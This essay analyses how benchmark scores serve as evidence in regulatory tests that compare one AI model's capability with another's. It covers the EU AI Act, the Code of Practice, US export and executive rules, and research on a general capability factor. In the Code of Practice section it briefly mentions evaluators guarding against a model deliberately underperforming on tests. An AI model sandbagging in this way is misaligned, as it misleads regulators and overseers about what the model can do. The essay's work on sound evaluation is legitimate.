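# Benchmark Scores as Evidence in Regulatory Tests of Whether One AI Model Is as Capable as Another

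## What a capability-parity test is and where the law uses one

A capability-parity test is a legal or policy test whose outcome depends on how capable one AI model is compared with another. The candidate model is the one whose legal status is at issue, and the reference model is the one it is compared with. If the candidate matches the reference, its developer may have to submit risk assessments and regular reports to the authorities and put security measures in place. If it falls short, the developer may have to do much less.

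The European Union's AI Act contains a capability-parity test, and so does the code of practice that companies can follow to comply with the Act. A US export rule of January 2025, which the government repealed in November 2026, came close to containing one. Under such rules, someone has to show that one model is, or isn't, as capable as another, and the usual evidence is benchmark scores.

### Models, benchmarks and scores

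The rules cover general-purpose AI models, the kind behind today's chatbots and coding assistants. A developer makes one by running an enormous amount of text, and often images and audio, through a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training software changes these numbers repeatedly until the program gets good at predicting the data. The resulting model can translate a letter, write software or explain a tax form, though nobody built it for any of those jobs in particular.

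Article 3(63) of the AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. That is hard to check, and officials decided that listing the necessary tasks wasn't feasible, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use a rule of thumb instead. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as a multiplication) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model that can only play chess doesn't qualify, even if its training exceeded that threshold.

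A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, if a benchmark has 500 exam questions worth one mark each, a model that gets 430 right scores 86%, and one that gets 410 right scores 82%. These scores don't by themselves show that the first model is more capable, because they record only what each model did on those questions with a particular set of prompts, tools and computing budget. Testers call that package elicitation, because its purpose is to bring out what the model can do. The legal question is broader and covers what the model could do across all sorts of work, including work that nobody has tested. A score may also mislead because the model saw the questions during training or because its developer wanted a low score. A comparison relies on two scores, either of which could be wrong, and the models often come from different companies.

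### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Write C for the candidate's capability and R for the reference model's, and pretend for a moment that both are numbers on one scale. A rule can then turn on any of three statements about the difference between them:

- The not-above claim: the candidate is no more capable than the reference model, so C − R ≤ 0.
- The at-least claim: the candidate matches or exceeds the reference model, so C − R ≥ 0.
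- The equivalence claim: the two models differ by less than a stated margin m in either direction, so −m < C − R < m.

The margin is the largest difference that the test treats as negligible. Rule-makers can also add a margin to the one-sided claims, where its sign determines whether the test is lenient or cautious. A lenient not-above test requires C − R ≤ m, so a slightly stronger candidate can pass, while a cautious one requires C − R ≤ −m, so the candidate must be weaker by at least m.

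A capability-parity test is an awkward legal standard because the companies with the most at stake usually run the tests. Only the difference between the two models' scores counts, so a company can shift the result in its favor by changing either score.

| Claim | Who gains if the candidate scores high, or the reference scores low | Who gains if the candidate scores low, or the reference scores high |
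|---|---|---|
| Not-above, as a ground for exemption | Anyone who wants the full duties to apply | The candidate's provider |
| At-least, as a trigger for duties | Anyone who wants the duties to apply | The candidate's provider |
| Equivalence, as a ground for treating two models alike | Whoever asserts it, if the candidate would otherwise fall short | Whoever asserts it, if the candidate would otherwise come out ahead |

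A provider seeking an exemption claims that its model is not above the reference, while a provider avoiding a duty denies that its model is at least as good. In both cases, the provider benefits if its own model looks weak and the reference looks strong. The usual worry about benchmarks is that developers push their scores up to sell a product, but here the same company might also want a low score for its regulatory file.

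A provider would be claiming equivalence if, for example, it wanted to treat a compressed version of a model as the same as the original. Article 51(1)(b) of the AI Act uses the word "equivalent", but its test is one-sided, because a model far above the frontier would hardly escape regulation on the ground that it wasn't equivalent to the frontier.

### "Match or exceed" in the AI Act

The AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The strictest rules apply to providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", who have to evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack.

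A model belongs in this class under Article 51(1)(a) if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". This is an at-least claim that compares the model with the whole frontier.

The definition specifies no reference model, margin or list of benchmarks. It is unclear whether a model would qualify if it matched the leaders in mathematics but trailed badly everywhere else, or whether it has to match the single best model or only belong to the leading group. The European Commission leans towards the looser reading, since it equates having high-impact capabilities with being "amongst" the most advanced models. It also expects the bar to move as models improve. Because the definition refers to "recorded" capabilities, a stronger model that a laboratory keeps to itself presumably can't raise the bar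 until somebody has documented what it can do.

The Commission can also designate a model as part of the class under Article 51(1)(b), on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts, if it finds that the model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to high-impact capabilities. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria for that decision, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the kinds of input and output, the tools the model can access and the number of business and end users. Benchmark results are also included, as one factor in an overall judgment.

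For most models, though, both routes start with the amount of computation used in training rather than a comparison of capabilities. Under Article 51(2), the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. *Recital 111*, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, explains that the legislators regarded computing power as one of the relevant approximations of capability at the time, expected the threshold to change with the technology, and wanted benchmarks to supplement it. The European Commission can change the threshold and add benchmarks through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, and its Joint Research Centre has proposed a formula for combining benchmark scores. When the Commission issued its guidelines in July 2025, it had not adopted such an act, and every trigger for notification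 was an amount of computation.

### Rebutting the presumption

The comparison is used again when a provider contests the presumption. A provider should estimate its total training computation before the main training run begins. If the estimate crosses 10^25, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission, giving the figure to two significant digits. Under Article 52(2), it may attach "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks.

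One way to argue this is to deny that the model has high-impact capabilities at all, and benchmark scores are the natural evidence for that. The European Commission accepts both actual results and forecasts, such as those from scaling analyses, which extrapolate from smaller or earlier training runs. It strongly advises providers to add other information that bears on capability, such as the architecture, the number of parameters, the handling of the training data, the expected tools and the amount of text the model can take in at once. The provider carries the burden of proof, and its arguments must meet the standard of "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. How far the model exceeds the computing threshold also matters, so the presumption should be easier to rebut for a model at 1.1 × 10^25 operations than for one at 8 × 10^25 with the same scores.

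A provider may instead accept that its model is at the frontier but argue that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission does not let the provider base this argument on safeguards it has added or plans to add, though those safeguards count towards the duty to reduce risk once the model is in the systemic-risk class.

A parity test may depend on a forecast, because the provider may be arguing about a model that doesn't exist yet. The Commission asks whether that model is among the most advanced at the time of notification, so the provider compares a forecast of its own model some months ahead with its rivals' current models. This timing works against the provider when leading models are improving quickly, because a model that would look ordinary on release can look advanced on the day of the filing.

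Filing arguments doesn't suspend the provider's duties. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model met the legal condition. If it accepts them, the duties end when the provider is told of the decision, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or if its information was substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading. The Commission can then reverse its decision, which gives it some protection against low scores that later prove wrong, provided somebody discovers the error. Even a provider whose arguments succeed can later face designation under Annex XIII. A designated provider can request reassessment after six months if it gives new reasons.

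No provider seems to have tried this route publicly yet, so it is hard to know what set of scores would convince the Commission.

### "Similarly safe or safer" in the Code of Practice

A much more detailed parity test applies to providers already in the class. Companies can voluntarily sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Under Appendix 2 of the code's *Safety & Security Chapter* (European Commission, July 2025), a signatory may take some shortcuts with a new model if it can show that the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". The comparison is separate for each risk, so a model could qualify on biological weapons risk but not on cyberattack risk.

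The reference model must meet three conditions. First, either it was on the market before the chapter was published, or it has passed the full risk assessment and the EU's AI Office has received the report on it. Second, the signatory has enough insight into the model's design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. Third, there are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

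The market-date condition is generous, since every model released before July 2025 meets it without any assessment under the code. This matters less over time, because a new model is unlikely to score below one that old. The insight condition is stricter. The code treats it as met for a signatory's own models, and for other models only if the signatory has all the information it would need to do the full assessment itself, including the parameters. A rival's closed model will almost never qualify. The reference will therefore usually be the signatory's own earlier model, and the same company will produce both sets of scores.

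The candidate must then meet three conditions. First, the signatory must not foresee any materially different way for the harm to come about. Second, the candidate's scores on relevant "light-weight benchmarks", covering both general capabilities and capabilities specific to the risk, must all be "lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" the reference model's. The benchmarks must be at least state of the art, but the signatory picks them. Signatories may disregard minor increases in capability that bring no material increase in risk. Third, the signatory must know of no differences between the models that could materially raise the risk.

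The word "all" makes the test hard to pass. Suppose the two models are equally capable and the signatory runs ten benchmarks, each with some random noise. Ignoring ties, the candidate has an even chance of scoring lower on any one benchmark. If the noise is independent, its chance of scoring lower on all ten is 1 in 2^10, or 1 in 1,024. Without some tolerance, the test would reject nearly every pair of equal models. The phrase about a negligible margin of error is presumably there to prevent that, but it has no number attached.

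Signatories must also allow for uncertainty, for instance from measurement error or missing information about the reference model, "by incorporating a sufficiently wide safety margin". It isn't obvious how this margin fits with the allowance for negligible error, which works in the opposite direction, so two honest companies could reach different answers from the same scores. On one reading, the candidate's score plus the safety margin must be at or below the reference model's score plus the negligible error on every benchmark. Whenever the safety margin is larger than the negligible error, the candidate must then score below the reference model to pass. On a looser reading, the safety margin applies to the overall judgment, and a tie is enough.

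The elicitation rules give some protection against a conveniently low score. Signatories have to run these benchmarks to the same standard as their other model evaluations, with state-of-the-art prompts, tools and computing budgets, and they have to minimise the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. However, Appendix 2 does not explicitly require signatories to test both models in the same way.

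The largest benefit to a signatory is that it no longer needs independent outside evaluators to test the model for the risk in question. It also does not have to give outside evaluators free access after release to the most capable version, the version with the fewest safeguards and the models' written-out reasoning. If the model qualifies for every risk the signatory has identified, the signatory may also skip the updated report otherwise required every six months on its most capable models.

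The signatory still has to identify the risks, run its own evaluations and send the AI Office a report before release, justifying how both the reference model and the candidate meet the criteria. So the exemption mostly removes outside evaluation. This is a slight concern, because an outside evaluator would be best placed to notice that the scores behind the exemption were too low.

A reference model can also lose its status. Suppose a company has cleared model B by comparing it with model A, and researchers then discover that A is far more useful to hackers than anyone thought. The company has six months either to find another safe reference model for B or to complete the steps it had skipped. In the meantime, B can stay on the market under the lighter regime.

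The code probably prevents chains in which B passes by comparison with A, C by comparison with B, and so on, with a negligible increase each time. Ten steps of half a point would add up to five points. A recent reference model must have completed the full assessment, and the code's drafters described a model that passes by comparison as exempt from parts of it. But they did not explicitly rule chains out.

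The chapter sets out another parity test in a single sentence. Under Commitment 6, signatories must protect their models against theft and unauthorised access, but a model is exempt if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose parameters anyone can download. The exemption is reasonable, since there is little point in guarding a model when anyone can download a better one. Unlike Appendix 2, however, the test doesn't mention benchmarks, a margin, or how to treat a model that is worse at most things and better at one. "Inferior" also means strictly weaker, so a model that only ties with a downloadable one is not exempt.

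### The US export rule that counted operations

The US government applied the same logic about free models in January 2025, in what people call the AI diffusion rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad (BIS, 2025). Closed models are those whose weights the developer keeps private. The control covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations. It did not cover open-weight models, whose weights are free to download. It also did not cover closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one, because a hostile government or terrorist group would have no reason to steal those.

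The binding text, in Note 2 to the control, compares training operations, although BIS's explanation of the exclusion sounds like a test of whether one model is no more capable than another. The threshold is the number of operations it would take, using the most efficient published methods, to train a model as capable as the most advanced model with published weights. Capability is judged by "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks". A closed model is excluded if its training took fewer operations than that threshold.

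The comparison was therefore between two amounts of computing. Benchmarks were used only to set the cut-off, and an exporter never had to run one on its own closed model. If the cut-off had been 2 × 10^26 operations, a company with excellent methods could have used 1.5 × 10^26 to train a model that outperformed every open model, and exported it without a licence. A company with less efficient methods that used 3 × 10^26 would have needed a licence even if its model was worse than the best open model.

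This worry was reasonable, because BIS observed in the same document that closed developers' private advances let them get more capability out of the same amount of computing. BIS also decided that, for the sake of certainty, the threshold number of operations would not fall as algorithms improved. Exporters would have had a stable rule, but it would have allowed the export of increasingly strong closed models.

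The exclusion also probably covered no models when it came out. BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations. If the published methods were roughly as good as those behind the best open model, the cut-off was below 10^26 operations, where closed models were already free of the control. The exclusion would have started to matter only as open models grew.

In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it was withdrawing the rule. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the announcement was not a final action, and the rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations until a new BIS rule on remote access to advanced chips took effect on 19 November 2026. The law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the new rule removed the control on model weights along with the rest of the old rule. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets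 Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that BIS had already announced that it would not enforce the old rule. The old rule is now useful mainly as a drafting example, because it shows how a test can look like a comparison of capabilities but be something else.

### A threshold with no reference model

The other recent American measure, Executive Order 14409, uses benchmarks directly but does not compare models with each other. President Trump signed the order, titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It gave several departments 60 days to create a classified process for benchmarking AI models' advanced cyber capabilities, and to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, in consultation with other officials.

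Developers can ask the government whether a model under development meets the designation, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. These steps are all voluntary, and this section of the order cannot be used to create a licensing requirement.

Unlike a parity test, a threshold like this requires the government to measure only one model, well enough to say whether it is above or below the threshold. The government doesn't need a reference model, so nobody can influence the result by making another model look stronger. The threshold also stays the same when competitors improve, unless the government moves it, whereas the AI Act's bar rises with the frontier by definition. But the order covers only cyber capabilities, so a model could be far ahead in general ability and still fall below the threshold.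 And because the tests are classified, outsiders cannot check the results, which has led to a separate dispute.

### Why counting operations is becoming less reliable

Lawmakers turned to computing thresholds because these thresholds avoid most of these difficulties. A developer can estimate a model's training computation before training starts, with simple arithmetic. The technical notes to the diffusion rule contain the standard calculation for a simple network. If the network has N parameters, running one piece of data forward through it takes about 2N operations, and working backward to correct the parameters takes another 4N. Training on D pieces of data therefore takes about 6ND operations. For a language model, the pieces are tokens, which are roughly fragments of words. A model with 400 billion parameters would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations after about 4.2 trillion tokens.

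A developer can train a small model on text that a larger model wrote, which passes on some of the larger model's ability with relatively little computation. BIS therefore required exporters to count the operations used to generate the data if more than a tenth of the training operations used unpublished data from a single other model. If that model's weights were also unpublished, exporters had to count the operations used to train it too. Recital 111 likewise includes synthetic data generation in the EU's total. A developer that buys its data from someone else may have trouble finding out how many operations went into generating it.

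The deeper problem is that the amount of capability a developer gets per operation keeps changing. BIS claimed only that more computing goes with better performance for a given architecture, and it expected that better measures might turn up. The European Commission also calls training computation an imperfect proxy. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, training that took 10^26 operations at the start would take 10^25 after a little over two years. A fixed threshold would gradually stop marking the frontier, even if no one broke a rule.

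In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year had taken under 10^26 operations to train. Some of those models advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that outsiders' estimates of the company's training computation had typically been too high, so a regulator without access to a developer's records could easily misjudge whether a model was above or below a compute threshold.

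The lower threshold has the opposite problem of covering too many models. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter published a statement alongside it. They had assumed that about 5 to 15 providers would face the systemic-risk duties, which were meant to cover only the most advanced models. But they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 operations within a few years. They urged the European Commission to raise or otherwise update the threshold, consider criteria based on capability, and give providers a quick and reliable way to contest the presumption.

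A threshold of 10^25 training operations will therefore cover many models that are far from the frontier, and a threshold of 10^26 has already missed some frontier models. Legislators still use such thresholds. California's SB 53, the state's 2025 transparency law for frontier AI, applies to models with more than 10^26 training operations, and the FRONTIER Act bill also relies on a computing threshold. SB 53 requires developers to include later fine-tuning in the total, which may bring some models above the threshold, but a frontier model with a total below 10^26 is outside the law's definition of a frontier model. Lowering the threshold would cover such a model, but also many ordinary ones. To distinguish frontier models from ordinary ones, a regulator needs some measure of what the models can do.

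## Choosing benchmarks that stand for general capability

Neither the EU's parity tests nor the old US export rule specifies which benchmarks to use, so somebody has to choose them, and the choice can determine the result. If the candidate is better at mathematics and the reference model is better at coding, a set of three mathematics tests and one coding test will probably put the candidate ahead.

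An evaluator who treats a benchmark score as evidence of general capability needs a reason to think the result carries over to tasks the benchmark leaves out. That reason could come from the benchmark's content, or from evidence that models that do well on it also do well on other tasks.

### Construct validity and coverage

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score supports claims about what the test is supposed to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where nobody can observe a trait such as personality directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) applies it to AI by splitting each benchmark into a phenomenon (the ability of interest), a task that stands in for it, and a metric that scores the answers. Coverage, which psychologists call content validity, is the extent to which the tasks include every important part of the phenomenon.

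In GSM8K, a popular set of about 8,500 school maths word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve the problems and give a short answer, and the metric is whether that answer exactly matches the correct one. Its coverage is narrow, since the problems stop at grade-school level and include no calculus or proofs. The metric is also crude, because a model gets full marks for reaching the right number through bad reasoning and may get none for good reasoning if its answer is badly formatted.

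A benchmark with harder questions doesn't necessarily cover a capability better. AIME, an American maths competition, bans calculators, so its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with. Bean and colleagues point out that a model's AIME score therefore wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers.

Another check is whether a benchmark correlates with the tests it should. A good maths benchmark should correlate strongly with other maths tests and less strongly with tests of unrelated subjects. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, published correlations for 591 models. GSM8K's correlations with four other sets of maths questions ranged from 0.62 to 0.80, while its correlation with a test of health knowledge was 0.75. The maths correlations were lowered partly by noise in the other maths sets, which had only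 29 to 53 questions each. Still, GSM8K doesn't look like a clean measure of mathematical reasoning. For a parity test, that is more of an advantage than a drawback, because a maths test that predicts health knowledge is probably measuring something broader than maths.

Most benchmarks come with little evidence that they measure what they claim to measure. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts assess 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks, selected from 46,114 conference papers. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took all their questions from datasets that were easy to get.

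These percentages are rough, because two experts assessing the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). None of the papers is from after 2024, either. Still, an evaluator can't assume that a benchmark measures what its name suggests.

### The case for one general ability

The choice of benchmarks may matter less if they overlap so much that a few can stand in for the rest. Researchers test this idea with factor analysis, a method psychologists use to study human intelligence.

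Suppose each model has a general ability g, and its score on benchmark j is λⱼg plus a part specific to that benchmark, with everything rescaled to have the same spread. The loading λⱼ measures how strongly the score depends on general ability. Two benchmarks with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 across models, and general ability would account for 0.9², or 81%, of the variation in scores on the first. Factor analysis estimates the loadings from the correlations. If one factor can't reproduce the correlations, the researcher adds another.

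Ilić and Gignac ran such an analysis on twelve tests. Every pair correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for tests of human cognitive ability. A general factor explained 66% of the variation, against 40 to 50% in humans. However, the structure they had predicted, with four narrower abilities under the general one, produced no usable solution, and a single factor fitted badly. They settled on a general factor plus one for knowledge and reading, with extra links between three pairs of closely related tests. The general factor seems well supported, but they chose the rest of the structure after seeing the data.

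Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used a related method, principal component analysis, which finds weighted sums of scores that capture as much of the variation as possible. Across 77 open models and eight benchmarks, one component captured nearly 80% of the variation and three captured about 97%, far above the 37.5% that the top three of eight components must always capture. The largest component was roughly an average of all eight benchmarks, and the other two gave more weight to reasoning and programming.

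They also used simple benchmarks and data from weaker models to predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, that is, when it carries out tasks over many steps. I

 find this more persuasive than the 97%, because a summary of old scores can fit well and still fail to predict anything new.

The third well-known study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), by contrast, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and concluded that capability is "not monolithic". Three factors, for comprehension, reasoning and predicting the next word, explained 82% of the variation, and the correlations between them were only 0.22 to 0.51. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting text, so a single score could hide that trade-off. The researchers acknowledged that the fit was poor with so few models, so the study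 is fairly weak evidence against a general factor.

### Reasoning models and agents

These studies used models from early 2024 or earlier. Since then, developers have trained models to reason at length before they answer and to work as agents, which could have made the abilities less correlated.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that the largest component of scores on four benchmarks explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among models from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived. The earlier group had only eight models, though, and the later one had four. With four models, the largest component must explain at least a third of the variation even if there is no pattern. Krakauer treats the result as descriptive, and samples this small can't support much more.

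Larger samples still show a dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explained 75% of the variation in scores across 156 models and ten benchmarks. In *One Capability or Many*, Zhu (2026) used public leaderboard scores from July 2026 for the 96 model configurations that had results on all twelve benchmarks in the study. A standard statistical rule supported only one factor, and the four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work or agent tasks didn't form a separate one.

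Zhu then hid each work benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The three factors predicted better than the average with linear methods but worse with tree-based ones, which fitted worse overall. So the average captures most of the predictable variation, and the benchmarks probably share a little more structure that it misses.

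| Study | Models | Benchmarks or tasks | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors explain 82% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | A general factor explains 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | One component explains nearly 80%, three about 97% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | One factor explains 75% |
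| Zhu | 96 | 12 | The largest of three factors holds 74.5% of the shared variation |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because some are shares of the total variation and Zhu's is a share of the variation that benchmarks have in common. The number of factors also depends on the rule for counting them. Zhu notes that Maimon and colleagues found eight factors using 60 models and 44 benchmarks.

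### Why a general factor doesn't make two models equal

The models aren't independent, which is one reason for caution. Many are modified copies of the same few originals, and most developers train on overlapping text from the internet. Ilić and Gignac tried to deal with this by cutting their sample from 3,862 models to 591, and the results hardly changed. But the last step of their filter compared names and parameter counts, so two copies of one model with very different names could both remain in the sample.

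A bigger problem is that newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, so any two benchmarks will correlate if the sample spans several years. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, warns that this inflates some correlations even on tests where current models differ. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half the variation in the main factor. Removing the effect of date from every score cut that factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the uncertainty range included no drop.

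Zhu borrowed the idea from Ryan Kearns's master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). Kearns removed the effect of model size instead, and the average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

A parity test usually compares models that are already close in capability, and the correlations are much less informative for such models. Suppose two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.79 across all models, the average in Zhu's data, and depend equally on general ability. Suppose also that among leading models the variance in general ability is a tenth as large, while the benchmark-specific variance is unchanged. The correlation among leading models is then (0.79 × 0.1) / (0.79 × 0.1 + 0.21), or about 0.27. A benchmark that separates a 2023 model from a 2026 model very well may therefore be nearly useless for ranking two models from the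 same month.

Even when benchmarks are highly correlated, two particular models can differ greatly on one of them. When Zhu used the average of eleven benchmarks to predict a work benchmark, the typical error was 0.47 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the usual spread between models. If the errors for two models are independent, the typical error in the predicted gap between them is √2 × 0.47, or about 0.67. Two models with the same average could therefore easily be two-thirds of a standard deviation apart on the work benchmark.

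Two models can have almost the same combined benchmark score but different strengths. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, ran four benchmarks on 33 models in a trial for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The models' combined scores ranged from about −4 to 3, with DeepSeek-V3 at 1.83 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.78. But DeepSeek-V3 got 66.2% on the hardest problems in a maths benchmark and Claude got 56.6%, while Claude led by 5.5 points on a coding test. Whether the two models are equally capable therefore depends on what they are used for.

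Such differences can follow a pattern. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the largest component accounts for about half the variation in scores. Models rank high on a much smaller and statistically borderline component if they are good at agent tasks but weaker at vision and advanced maths. The five highest-ranked models on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness".

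Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. Models may have one underlying ability that affects their performance on everything, or they may have many separate abilities that developers improve at the same time because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way, but the difference matters to a regulator, because a few good benchmarks also provide evidence about untested tasks if there is only one ability. If there are many, a developer could build a model that is exceptional at something the benchmarks don't test, with little change in its general score.

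Vanschoren (2025) argues in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* that a model below the frontier on general benchmarks could still help with a cyberattack. A low general score is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, even when it is good evidence that the model is behind the frontier.

### Rating the demands of each task

An evaluator could instead measure several abilities separately and compare the resulting profiles. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend a method called Annotated Demand Levels (ADeLe) in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (2025). They proposed it to the Joint Research Centre for deciding whether a model counts as general-purpose, but it could also be used to test whether one model is as capable as another.

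One objection to averaging benchmark scores is that benchmarks differ in difficulty and in how many answers a model can get right by guessing. A score of 70% on an easy test may show less ability than 40% on a hard one. The ADeLe method therefore rates individual questions. A language model follows a written rubric to rate how much of each ability, such as logical reasoning or verbal comprehension, a question requires. The ADeLe collection contains over 16,000 rated questions from existing benchmarks.

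The evaluator then runs a model on the questions and calculates its success rate at each level of demand. To measure logical reasoning at level 3, for example, the evaluator uses questions rated 3 for logical reasoning and drops any that are rated above 3 for any other ability. Otherwise a model might fail a logic question because it didn't understand the vocabulary. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time.

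Suppose the candidate reaches levels 5, 4 and 3 on reasoning, comprehension and search, while the reference model reaches 4 on all three. Their averages are equal, but the candidate is stronger at reasoning and weaker at search. A not-above test requires the candidate to be no more capable than the reference, and the separate levels show the evaluator that it fails on reasoning. A claim that the candidate passes would be much safer if it were at or below the reference on every ability than if the claim rested on an average.

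The profiles also help to predict results on new tasks, which is a useful check on whether the ratings mean anything. Burden and colleagues report an accuracy measure of 0.85 or higher, which means that, given a random success and a random failure, the method assigns the success a higher predicted chance of success at least 85% of the time.

The method still involves choices that affect the result. Burden and colleagues narrow fourteen abilities to four and accept that another selection would be defensible. They want to tie the levels to the share of people who can do each task, which requires human test results that mostly don't exist. The lawmaker also has to decide what happens when each model scores higher than the other on some abilities.

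### Criteria for a workable set

Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest a simpler route for the AI Act, using a basket of existing benchmarks and these selection criteria:

- Acceptance: researchers or AI companies already use the benchmark widely. A rough sign is more than 100 citations.
- Generality: it measures general capabilities or adds skills that the rest of the basket misses.
- Room at the top: the best models haven't already reached the maximum score.
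- Availability: developers can get all the questions and run the test themselves.
- Cost: a run costs no more than about $1,000, and one skilled person can set up and run the test within three days.

The criteria conflict, because developers have had the most time to practise on cheap, popular, public tests, and realistic work tasks tend to cost more. Hobbhahn and colleagues would save money by using only 50 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix faults in real software. Each task is then worth two percentage points, so small differences between models don't show up in the scores.

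Citations are also a poor guide to quality, since GSM8K would pass that criterion easily. I

would put more weight on generality, and on whether a benchmark helps to predict scores on tests outside the basket.

### Saturation and false parity

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. For example, a test might have 480 easy questions and 20 hard ones. Model A answers all the easy questions and 12 of the hard ones, for 98.4%. Model B answers all the easy questions and 4 of the hard ones, for 96.8%. The gap is only 1.6 points, although A solves 60% of the hard questions and B solves 20%.

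This is false parity, and its legal effect depends on the claim being made. Under the code of practice, a company could present a stronger model as no more capable than its old one. Under the AI Act's "match or exceed" test, a weaker model could appear to match the most advanced models. A test on which every model scores near zero also creates false parity.

Hobbhahn and colleagues would count a benchmark as saturated once the top three models are within one percentage point of the ceiling, and would review the basket every six months. This was their proposed basket, with the signs of saturation since:

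| Benchmark | Tasks | Signs of saturation |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions with ten possible answers | Hobbhahn and colleagues thought in 2025 that it might be almost saturated |
| GPQA Diamond | Science questions that can take an expert over 30 minutes | Not saturated in February 2025, but Krakauer estimates a ceiling of 92% from record scores up to the end of 2025 |
| MATH level 5 | The hardest problems in a maths benchmark | Apparently not saturated in February 2025, when the best model in the trial scored 95.2% |
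| HumanEval | Short programming problems | Plausibly saturated by May 2025 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 50 tasks | Faults in real software | No assessment in the proposal |
| MLE-bench Lite | Machine-learning engineering | No assessment in the proposal |

The one-point rule is too strict to catch some benchmarks that may be saturated. In the 2025 trial, the top three scores on HumanEval were 97.0%, 95.1% and 93.9%, so it wasn't saturated under the rule, even though the people who wrote the rule suspected it was. On the 50-task version of SWE-bench, a single run would have to be perfect to come within one point of 100%.

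Wrong answer keys make this worse, because even an ideal model can't reach 100%. If the real ceiling for GPQA Diamond is 92%, three models at 91.5% have saturated the test, but a regulator who assumes a ceiling of 100% would keep using it. Hobbhahn and colleagues would let the regulator assume a lower ceiling. That requires a good estimate, though, and Krakauer's comes from only eight record scores, so it could easily be a few points off. For frontier models in late 2026, a regulator would be prudent to assume that the first four benchmarks in the table can't establish parity unless new scores show otherwise.

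*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation by comparing the gap between models' scores with the noise in those scores. It divides the gap between the best and fifth-best models by its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference) to get R, then calculates a saturation index of exp(−R²), which is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. By this measure, 29 of 60 benchmarks were saturated, and older ones were more likely to be. Keeping the test questions private made little difference, but only four benchmarks did so, so this is weak evidence that privacy doesn't help prevent saturation.

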